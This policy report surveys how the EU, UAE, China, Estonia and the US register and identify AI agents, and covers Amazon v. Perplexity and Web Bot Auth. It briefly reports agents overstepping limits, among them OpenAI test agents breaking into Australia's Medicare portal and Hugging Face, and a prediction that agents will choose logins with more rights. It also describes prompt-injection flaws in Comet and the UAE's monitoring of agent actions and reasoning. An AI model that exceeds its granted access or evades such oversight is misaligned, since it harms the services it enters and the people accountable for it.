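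The register therefore lists products, not running agents. If fifty companies use the same agent to rank job applicants, that agent may have only one entry. A rejected applicant could find out who makes the product but not which companies use it, what criteria they gave it or what it did with her application. The logs that the Act requires of high-risk systems stay with the provider and the deployer.

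Most agents will not appear in the register. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents by what they do and which laws apply to them. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that writes code or searches the web normally is not. A customer service agent becomes high-risk if it takes part in credit or insurance decisions, as does an accounting agent if it assesses people's creditworthiness. The baker's flour-buying agent would not be in the register.

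The agents behind the three incidents of 2026 would almost certainly not have to be registered either, because contributing code, researching health spending and taking a cybersecurity test are not listed uses. The harm came from what the agents did while carrying out these tasks, which a register organised by intended purpose does not record.

The register will not be in practical use for another year, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, but the duty to register does not apply to such products as a class. Once the duties apply, a provider that fails to register could face the same maximum fine as one that breaches the disclosure duty in Article 50.

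The delay may help, because it is unclear whether some agents could comply. The AI Act treats a system as a fixed product and requires a new assessment if someone modifies it substantially. But an agent's behaviour can change without a new release, as it builds up memory and gains new tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This inventory would contain much more information about the agent than its register entry, but the provider does not have to publish it.

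### The UAE's control tower

The UAE's system is the only one of the three designed to record what agents do. On 14 October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai that the country already had an "Agent Control Tower". *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, quotes him as saying that every deployed agent must connect to it. The longer quotation in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* shows that he meant agents "on the UAE federal government side", so private companies in Dubai have no such duty.

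The control tower logs each agent's actions and its "thoughts", presumably the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Other AI agents and human auditors check the logs continuously to make sure no agent exceeds its authority. The record of actions is probably more reliable, since a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its behaviour.

Al Olama suggested that this was the first public mention of the tower, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). His reported remarks leave open who may read the logs, how long the government keeps them, and what happens to a department that runs an agent without connecting it. They also leave open whether a citizen who thinks an agent has treated her unfairly can see the record of her own case.

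The system will have to handle many agents quickly, because the UAE government wants AI to run half of federal services and operations within two years. It has started with four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer satisfaction and technical support. *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that each ministry has a team for the change led by its minister or agency head. There should therefore always be a senior person to answer for an agent.

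Officials also assessed the risk of each service. They found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, and they are not considering agents for the other 30%, where a mistake would do too much damage. Khaleej Times gives passport renewal as an example of a suitable task and reports that no agent may make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood. These categories can overlap, because a person who works abroad may lose her job if an agent wrongly refuses to renew her passport.

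A complete log does not by itself prove who acted. Suppose the tax agent used a human official's login. The control tower would record that the agent had opened a taxpayer's file, but the tax database would show the official as the user. McMullen considers the tower a serious step and a foundation for further controls. She recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to an accountable person or institution, and having the system check the agent's authority each time it acts. She also wants signed records that an auditor can verify without relying on the agent's supplier.

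The UAE can require all this without a law on agents because the government decides which agents to use, owns the systems they need, and can shut out any agent that is not connected. But the tower can log only the agents that somebody connects. It would have no record of a civil servant pasting case files into an agent on her own phone. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have staff who use agents without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

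### How the three compare

| | Who has to take part | What the record contains | What happens to an agent outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Opinions of May 2026 | Companies in sensitive sectors, once regulators have defined them | Undecided; the planned platform would cover the agent's identity, abilities, developer and certificates | The Opinions set no penalty |
| China: device notice of November 2026 | Makers of phones and similar devices with preinstalled agents, and the agents' developers | A unique code for each agent, and which agent versions suit which devices | The device could fail its network tests |
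| EU: register of high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses, and public authorities that use them | The provider, the system and its intended purpose | From December 2027, a fine for the provider; public authorities must not use the system |
| UAE: control tower | Federal government bodies | Each agent's actions and reasoning | No announced penalty; the government can withdraw the agent |

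The rules that require more detailed records cover fewer people. The UAE logs everything an agent does, but only for agents that belong to the government. The EU covers private companies across 27 countries but asks only for a description of the product. None of these governments has tried to collect a full log from every private operator, and doing so would raise considerable objections over cost and privacy.

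The penalties also apply to organisations that are easy to find. A phone manufacturer needs permission to sell its devices, a software provider has customers in the EU, and a ministry answers to its government. Scott Shambaugh could not have used any of these systems to find the operator of MJ Rathbun.

### The case for rules by sector

The damage an agent can do depends heavily on what people use it for. The same model can suggest a recipe for rye bread or decide which of two hundred applicants gets an interview. A rule based on capability, such as the computing power used to train the model, would treat both uses alike, whereas one based on sector can exempt the recipe and require substantial evidence about the interview decision.

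Sector rules can also rely on regulators who already know the field. A banking supervisor has inspectors, access to banks' records and the power to withdraw a licence. It knows how to recognise a suspicious payment and can ask for an authority record that fits the transaction, such as a spending limit and a list of approved payees. A new agency covering AI agents in every sector would have to learn this for banks, hospitals and power stations at once.

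Another argument for starting with one sector is that the technology for checking an agent's authority is still immature. A government that required these checks everywhere would make many harmless agents illegal. If it started with one sector, it could find out how well the checks work and what they cost, while a student who uses an agent to correct spelling mistakes could carry on as before. The UAE took this approach when it assessed its services, and China does so by separating sensitive sectors from office work.

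### One task in several sectors

The main objection is that a general-purpose agent does not stay in one sector. Suppose the baker's assistant resigns, and the baker tells her agent to find a replacement and prepare for the new employee's first day. The agent ranks the candidates, which is recruitment, and sets up a monthly salary payment at the bank, which is finance. It also registers the new employee with the social insurance office. But the baker bought the agent as an office assistant, a kind of product for which China's Opinions recommend self-assessment and industry rules.

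Under the AI Act, ranking the candidates is a high-risk use. The company that sold the agent may have had no duty to register it, because it advertised a general assistant and perhaps told customers not to use it for recruitment. But anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Read literally, this could make the baker the provider of a recruitment system, with a duty to register it, because of one sentence she typed. She is unlikely to know this, and an authority is unlikely to find out.

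Nannini and colleagues note that legal scholars had already pointed out that the AI Act assumes separate products with stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved, while agents adapt, delegate work and use other companies' tools. China faces the same difficulty because the Opinions sort agents by where people use them, but also encourage agents that combine shopping, bill payment and office work and operate across several apps and devices. As such agents improve, a sector label will describe less of what they do.

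The UAE's control tower avoids part of the problem because the duty to connect depends on who operates the agent. A federal AI agent must stay connected whether it is renewing a passport or paying a supplier. This works for an operator with authority over all its agents, but it gives no guidance on agents outside the government.

Sector rules could work better if they applied when an agent tries to use a service. The bank would ask for an ID and proof of authority before setting up the salary payment, however the seller had described the agent. The social insurance office would do the same, but the apron shop would not need to. The baker would not have to predict every sector her agent might enter. China already requires a decision at this stage, since an agent may operate an app only with the developer's consent, although that rule concerns access and not identity.

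This solution depends on someone, such as a bank or public office, checking an agent's authority before letting it in. No one does that when the agent ranks the candidates on the baker's own computer, and the applicants may never learn that it was involved. To protect them, the baker herself would have to be given a duty, such as telling them about the agent and keeping a record of how it ranked them. Checking authority at entry also wouldn't stop agents that break in, as those at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face did.

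Blycha and colleagues instead propose a general legal registry, in which one registration would cover an agent in every sector. They argue that today's protocols cannot show who is legally responsible for an agent or whether that person validly granted its authority. A general registry would solve the baker's problem, since she would register once and not need to know which tasks count as recruitment. It would also burden the student again and raise again the question of what to do about operators who don't register.

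The two approaches can be combined. A general ID needs to establish only who is responsible for the agent, which changes little from one task to the next. The limits on the agent's authority vary by task, and a bank can decide better than a national registry what proof it needs before it pays out €2,000 a month.

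## Optional registers in Estonia and the United States

A national ID for agents can be voluntary. An Estonian bill would let people register their agents, and a bill in the US Senate would reward registration with access to the largest online platforms. Neither had become law by December 2026. Both raise the question of whether a government can persuade operators to identify their agents without banning unidentified ones.

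### Estonia's agent code

On 16 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, accepted his AI advisory council's proposal that the country be the first to create official digital identities for AI agents. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that the government wanted people to be able to give an agent limited powers instead of access to everything. They could specify that it may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a certain amount. The June promise therefore covered a record of the agent's authority as well as an ID.

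Some people in Estonia already use agents without such limits. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, who uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts. He only occasionally enters a code himself in Smart-ID, an app for logging in and signing.

The bill that followed in the autumn is more modest. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, stressed that agents would not receive identities of their own. A person could register an additional code for herself in a central database, called an agent code, for use when an agent acts on her behalf. The ministry dropped its earlier plans to let companies register agents and to let one person register several, so at first only private individuals could register, with one agent each. The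 baker could register the agent that helps with her personal tax return, but if her bakery is a company, it could not register the agent that buys flour.

If the baker's agent submitted that tax return and gave its code, the tax authority could look the code up, see that the agent belongs to her, and record that the agent rather than the baker sent the return. If she later disputed a figure, this would help establish who had entered it. But the database, as ERR News describes it, would show only which agent acts for whom, not whether the baker had allowed the agent to submit the return or only to prepare it. The limits Michal promised in June would have to come from another part of the system, which nobody has yet designed.

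### Registration without a way to prove identity

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent the ministry 11 pages of criticism. It called the bill deficient and contradictory, said that passing it in its current form would be dangerous, and advised the other ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, gave the main technical reason in an interview, ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht*. Giving an agent a number is useless unless the agent can prove the number is its own. Estonians prove who they are with an ID card or a phone and a PIN, but the bill gives agents no equivalent. Typing the number into a form would prove little, since anyone who had seen it could do the same.

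Ansper argues that an agent should not log in with its owner's ID card. Suppose the tax authority gives the baker two accounts, a full one for her and one for her agent that can only prepare returns. If the same card opens both, the authority cannot tell who is logging in, and the agent can choose the account with more rights. Ansper expects agents to abuse this choice sooner or later, because they are good at finding ways around obstacles. Each agent therefore needs its own means of logging in, even if one person has a hundred agents. These logins need to be as secure as an ID card, because otherwise people who gave an agent all their powers would lower the security of the whole system.

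Ansper also doubts that a central register is necessary. He thinks much of the technology behind the EU's digital identity wallet could be reused for agents, and that organisations could already solve the problem for their own services. A bank, for example, could give the baker's agent a login that lets it see her balance but not make payments. This would enforce a limit that the agent code alone cannot enforce. But she would need a separate arrangement with every bank and authority, and a stranger harmed by her agent would have no common register to look it up in.

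Ats Albre, president of the Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL), told ERR News that it was not clear enough who would be responsible for what if, for example, an entrepreneur asked an agent to send company data to the national statistics office. He wanted the person who uses the agent to remain responsible, just as the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner is responsible when it spreads a dog's mess across the floor. An explicit rule like this would make the register more useful to anyone an agent harms, but it might also put some people off registering if they believed they could avoid blame by staying out.

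ITL thought the government was moving in the right direction but opposed the bill as written, and the Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate also criticised it. The ministry allowed 12 days for consultation, according to Delovye Vedomosti's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах* (2026). By the deadline, only the Government Office had approved the bill. The newspaper described the other ministries as preferring to stay silent.

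Vahtras replied that the lack of a legal basis often holds up innovation, so she wanted the law ready while engineers worked on the technical solution. If they found it too complicated or expensive, the state could drop the plan without losing much. Her reply largely answers the charge that the plan is dangerous, provided that nobody relies on the codes before agents have a secure way to log in. It is a weaker answer to Ansper's complaint that lawyers had done their analysis without looking at the technology. If the engineers choose a design that needs no central register, parliament will have passed a law for a database that has no purpose.

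*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act. Delovye Vedomosti reported that day that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill still needs a majority in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, and no vote had been reported by December.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on 29 June. "AGENT" stands for Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer. The bill's main aim is to let people use an agent of their choice on a large platform, even if the platform prefers that they use its own.

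U.S. Senate records show that he introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, with no co-sponsors listed, and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If both chambers have not passed it by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The details below come from the June draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the introduced bill as having the same main parts.

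The bill applies to a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on her behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. Anyone who offers or operates such an agent is its provider, even if she runs it only for herself.

Suppose the baker lived in Ohio and wanted an agent to buy baking trays from an online retailer with 60 million American customers. The purchase would go roughly like this:

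1. The company that provides her agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let it do so through self-attestation, which means declaring that it meets the terms.
2. The baker authorises the agent to shop at this retailer.
3. The agent connects through an interface that the retailer must maintain for outside agents, and the retailer verifies that the request really comes on her behalf.
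4. The agent buys the trays on the same terms as if she had ordered them herself.
5. If she changes her mind about the agent, she revokes its permission, and the retailer may then shut it out.

The FTC, or an independent body it recognises, must evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft leaves open whether the agent may start work before the evaluation. If it may, a dishonest provider could have up to six months of access based only on its own claims.

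The retailer could not turn away a registered agent merely because it competes with the retailer's own. It could charge reasonable fees for heavy use and set security standards. If it refused an agent for failing those standards, it would have to report the reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem (the draft suggests 14 days). The provider could also appeal to the FTC.

### Duties to the user

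In return for access, the agent would owe its user duties similar to those of a lawyer or a trustee. It could not benefit itself at her expense, cause her foreseeable harm or act against her instructions. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and could not use her data for advertising. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. The user could not waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service.

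The agent would also have to keep a real-time record of its actions, but the draft limits how useful this record would be to investigators. Only the user has a right to see it, so a retailer that suspected fraud would have no right to it. The user can also have records deleted, so someone who used an agent to harass a stranger could tell it to erase the evidence.

The bill also handles identification indirectly. Under the draft, requests for access must be verifiable, and NIST has 180 days to identify open protocols, or write model standards, for checking an agent's identity, registration and delegated authority. That deadline is ambitious given how unfinished NIST's own work on agent identity is. CyberScoop reports that the bill would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the draft has no separate clause requiring this.

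Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that the basis for such duties exists yet. They depend on an agent being able to understand what its user wants, and on the user being able to understand what the agent did. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) also writes that keeping an agent faithful to its user, and verifying that it has stayed faithful, is a very hard technical problem. Without reliable tests, the FTC might have little evidence beyond a provider's declaration and users' complaints.

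The bill also does not settle who pays when an authenticated agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to prepare proposals on fraud, misuse and honest mistakes by agents. Warner has separately asked the Treasury how existing law divides the losses, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

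### A threshold for platforms

The bill covers only platforms that had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the previous year. It sets no threshold for the agent's abilities, its budget or the number of people who use it. An assistant with ten million users and a student's home-made agent would both have to register before using a large platform's interface, but an agent with a million dollars to spend at small wholesalers would not have to register.

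This makes sense for a competition law, because a platform with 60 million customers can shut rival agents out of a large market and a small shop cannot. Goodman compares the bill to a 1968 decision that made American telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network.

The threshold works less well as a rule about risk. A bank with 40 million customers would fall outside it, although an agent can empty an account there as easily as at a larger bank. The mill where the baker buys her flour would also fall outside it. Her agent could order forty tonnes without registering, so the mill would gain nothing from the law.

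### What registration is worth

| | Estonia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who may register | Private individuals, one agent each | Companies that provide agents, and people who run their own |
| What they gain | A way to tell the agent's actions from their own | A right for the agent to use large platforms as its user could |
| What they take on | No reported duties | Duties of loyalty, care, data protection and record-keeping |
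| What happens without registration | The agent carries on as before | The agent has no right to use the interface, and platforms may refuse it |
| Whether services must check | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Approved by the cabinet, awaiting parliament | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |

The Estonian bill gives people little reason to register until services use the codes. Vahtras told ERR News that the bill "creates no obligation for anyone", including service providers, so a bank could ignore the codes. Services will see little point in adapting their software until enough people have registered. The government could break this deadlock because it runs many of the services itself. For example, it could offer registered agents a restricted login to the tax authority, which would give the baker a safer alternative to handing over her ID card. That again depends on the secure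 login that Ansper says is missing.

The American reward is more valuable, because large platforms can otherwise refuse outside agents, and some do. But it is worth less to an agent that can work well without it. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Such an agent doesn't need the special interface, so its provider can avoid registration and the duties that come with it.

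Some providers would have good reason not to register. A company that makes money from advertising could not use data from its registered agents for that purpose. The FTC would also have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, which could ruin a provider with a million users. If platforms became good at recognising agents that use ordinary browsers, many of these companies might register anyway. If not, the register would mainly attract providers whose business already suits the rules.

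Losing registration would also be a limited penalty. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties, but CyberScoop notes that the agency could not stop platforms from working with that provider. Platforms could choose whether to keep accepting the agent, which makes deregistration much weaker than the off-switch that Hadfield proposes.

Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far this reward, compulsory access for outside agents, might give attackers more ways into a platform. If a malicious web page hijacked a registered agent, the agent would still have valid credentials and a legal right to enter. The platform could set security standards to reduce this risk, but it would have to justify them to the FTC.

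### From optional to compulsory

The American draft says that a large platform "may" deny access to an agent whose provider has not registered. If Congress changed "may" to "shall", large platforms would have to check registration and turn unregistered agents away, which is the duty Hadfield wants to place on businesses. That would bring the register close to a ban, but only on large platforms and only for the agents they could recognise.

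The same result could come about without Congress. If every large platform refused unregistered agents, a shopping agent would have to register to be of much use. Companies that sell such agents would then see little difference between a legal condition of access and a general duty to register. But the platforms would decide whether to require registration, and since they also have their own agents to promote, they might require it only when it suited them.

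Estonia is moving to make another voluntary digital service compulsory. Its data tracker, available since 2017, shows people which authorities have looked at their personal data. Authorities could choose whether to take part, and 22 databases have joined. The government has approved an amendment that would require state bodies to take part and extend the tracker to about 300 more databases, according to ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*. Like the bill on agent codes, the amendment would change the Public Information Act.

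The tracker is only a partial parallel, because it places duties on the state and gives citizens more control, whereas a compulsory agent register would place duties on citizens. Parliament would also have to change the register's design before making it compulsory. The register allows only one agent per person and none for companies, so compulsory registration would otherwise outlaw any agent beyond a person's first and every company agent.

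Vahtras has said the government will see how registration works and then discuss what to do next. A trial on volunteers is a sensible way to find out what the system costs and how often it fails. It would be much less useful for estimating how many people would obey a compulsory rule, because volunteers are unlikely to evade one.

### Agents that no reward would attract

For commercial shopping assistants, incentives could plausibly achieve most of what a ban would. A company that sells such an assistant needs access to the same platforms every day, and it loses customers if its agents cannot get in. If only registered agents had reliable access, most of these companies would probably register, and prosecuting the few that refused would add little.

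Under the draft, a registered agent has no greater rights than its user, so the reward for registering has no value to an operator who wants to do more than an ordinary user is allowed to do. Someone who wants to copy every price on a retailer's site, or buy hundreds of concert tickets under false names, would gain nothing by registering and would make the activity easier to detect. A fraudster whose agents pose as people has the same reason not to register.

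Other agents have no use for the reward because they already have the access they need, or take it, as OpenAI's agents did at Australia's Medicare portal and at Hugging Face. Those agents would not have fitted the bill's definition either, because they were not acting for consumers who had authorised them to manage an account. Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he introduced the bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But agents under test are closer to the subject of the Secure AI Development Act, another bill he announced that day. It would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

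Compared with a ban on unregistered agents, an optional register is least effective with careless operators. The person behind MJ Rathbun had no use for an agent that could manage their shopping account, and an Estonian agent code would have linked the agent to their identity, which they were trying to avoid. An optional register would probably not have helped Scott Shambaugh find them, but they might have registered if the law had required it.

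GitHub, or an individual project such as matplotlib, could give operators like this a reason to register by refusing contributions from unregistered agents, though it would still have to recognise agents whose operators don't declare them.

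## Shopping agents: Amazon v. Perplexity, the Stealth Bot bill and payment credentials

Amazon began turning undeclared agents away without waiting for a register. On 4 November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent whose requests to Amazon's servers looked like those of a person using Google Chrome. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself, and wanted to be free to refuse it after it did. By December 2026 Amazon had lost its main argument on appeal, and the courts had not decided whether such an agent must identify itself.

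### A browser that shops as its owner

The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Comet, a web browser that Perplexity launched in July 2025. A baker who is logged in to her Amazon account can ask the Assistant to buy her a rolling pin. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon receives requests only from the baker's computer.

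According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity had earlier bought goods for its subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that it managed. Amazon objected in November 2024 and says Perplexity agreed to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. When Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025, a Perplexity executive allegedly denied that it was "agentic". Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

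Amazon's evidence of disguise is Comet's user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser to a website. Comet sent the same string as Chrome. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because other browsers built on Google's code do the same so that websites work properly. Even a string that named Comet would not have shown whether the baker or the Assistant had clicked. But Amazon says other browsers with agents use a separate string for requests the agent initiates, so Perplexity could have done the same.

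In a letter sent four days before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) said that its Conditions of Use require every agent in the store to act transparently. In its public statement, Amazon went further and argued that apps which buy from other businesses on customers' behalf should also respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Researchers had also found flaws in Comet that let attackers steal users' data through hidden instructions, and Amazon argued that it could not manage this risk if it could not recognise Comet.

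Perplexity replied that its agent has the "same permissions" as the person it works for, according to *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*. By that reasoning, if the baker may buy a rolling pin on Amazon, she may choose the software that buys it. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice". It later told the appeal court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon could easily filter out an agent that identified itself, so Perplexity could hardly accept Amazon's first demand without also accepting the second.

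The comparison with food delivery only partly fits. A delivery app lists a restaurant's dishes under the app's own brand and handles the orders, so the restaurant may reasonably want a say. The Assistant is more like a friend who has borrowed the baker's laptop, except that it shops for many other people at the same time, and a flaw in Comet could affect all of its users at once.

### What the courts decided

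Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission "but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. In her view, a customer's consent was not enough if the shop objected.

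The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It defined the banned agent as one that can act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on websites for a user, as PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports. The ban would therefore have covered even an agent that asked the baker before every payment. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

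The central question in the appeal was who had entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity said that only Comet's users had (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amazon treated those users as intermediaries between Perplexity and the store, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

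On 4 August the appeal court lifted the injunction against Perplexity. It reasoned that only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon, so it is the user who accesses the site. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, the court did not need to decide whether it required Amazon's authorisation. The claim under California's anti-hacking law failed for the same reason.

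This reasoning is open to challenge, because Perplexity's servers tell the Assistant how to carry out the task. The court acknowledged that the Assistant relies on those instructions and cannot work entirely on its own, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. The provider would become the one that acts at some point, but nobody has yet defined where. He cites Ticketmaster's 2007 win against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets, even though the brokers ran the software themselves.

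The judges also worried that, because the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a civil one, Amazon's reading could make customers criminally liable for letting an agent in. A criminal ban on running undeclared agents could raise the same problem. The baker did not choose which string Comet sends and probably does not know that it sends one, yet she could be guilty because of a decision that Perplexity made. The offence would have to apply to whoever controls what the agent discloses, which for a commercial browser is its maker.

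Amazon's security argument might do better with more evidence. The court called it "weak" because Amazon had offered little proof of a risk to itself, according to Bristows' *Agentic AI*. The paper asks whether the attack on Hugging Face in July, after the hearing, would have changed the analysis. That attack shows what agents can do outside their operator's control, but it gives a court little evidence about whether the baker's purchase of a rolling pin endangers Amazon.

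### What remains undecided about identification

The appeal court expressly limited its ruling to the word "access" in the anti-hacking laws. It did not say that an agent may hide what it is, or that Amazon must serve it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give AI developers some protection.

The court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still set conditions for its customers. But its terms on agents bind customers who deploy an agent, not Perplexity, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The contract therefore places the duty on the baker, who cannot easily change how Comet presents itself. Amazon could close her account, but it would lose a customer, and it would have little reason to sue her over a rolling pin. Goldman adds that if many websites wrote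 such terms, people who did not study them could face serious legal claims for ordinary activities. He accepts that websites need some power to block hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more than they need.

The decision may also encourage companies to build agents that are hard to recognise. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts before it. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their agents use. A company that follows this advice will run its agent in the customer's browser, where a shop has the most trouble telling the agent from the customer. A company that runs agents in its own data centre can label them easily but has less protection under the ruling.

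In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

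At a November hearing, the judge indicated that a claim about actions by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Given the appeal court's reasoning, the outcome may depend on which computers contact Amazon when someone uses the mobile version.

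Amazon has also acted without going to court: on 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Customers saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's terms. Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and apparently stores customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use such details without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without an agent ID. A large shop can therefore already exclude some undeclared agents, and a legal duty to identify agents would help it mainly with those it cannot detect.

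### What the Stealth Bot bill would add

In July 2026 members of both parties in Congress backed a bill that would address part of this dispute by statute. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require AI-powered "stealth web crawlers" to disclose their identity and purpose when they access a website, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). Like the AI AGENT Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

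A duty to disclose purpose goes beyond the bot laws of California and the EU. It would let a newspaper admit a program that fetches one article to answer a reader's question and refuse one that copies the paper's whole archive to train a model. Neither program's disclosure would serve as a record of its authority.

Whether such a law covered Comet would depend on how it defined "crawler". A crawler is normally a program that moves from page to page and copies what it finds, for a search engine or a price comparison site. The Assistant is not a crawler in that sense, because it opens a few pages for one logged-in customer. A broader definition could include any software that chooses which pages to open, but it would need an exception for ordinary browsers, some of which load pages in advance to save time.

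A broader definition would still not settle who has to comply. If the law applied to whoever accesses the website, a court that followed the Ninth Circuit could decide that the duty fell on the baker. Congress could avoid that by naming the company that supplies the software. It would also have to choose penalties that suit different offenders. A heavy fine might persuade Perplexity, which operates openly in the United States, to comply, but not an anonymous scraper abroad. The website would also have to detect a program that was trying to look like a person before anyone could be fined.

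### Signed requests and the agents that do not sign

A name disclosed in a user-agent string is of little use because anyone can copy the text. Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds a signature that a website can check. The company behind an agent publishes a public key at a fixed address on its website. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the signature covers an expiry time and the name of the site the agent is visiting. The request also includes the address where the site can find the key.

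The shop, or a security company that filters traffic for it, fetches the key and verifies the signature. It then applies its own policy, which might let the agent compare prices but not check out.

A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever controls the key on that website. A fraudster can set up a website and sign requests too, so the shop also needs a list of operators it trusts. The signature does not identify the baker or prove that she approved a purchase.

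The method works best for agents in a company's data centre, because the private key stays on the company's machines. It is harder to use for a browser that anyone can download, such as Comet. If every copy contained the same private key, someone would soon extract it and sign their own requests. Perplexity could instead give each copy its own key, or have its servers sign every request. Signing on its servers would involve them more closely in each visit to Amazon, which could weaken the argument that succeeded on appeal.

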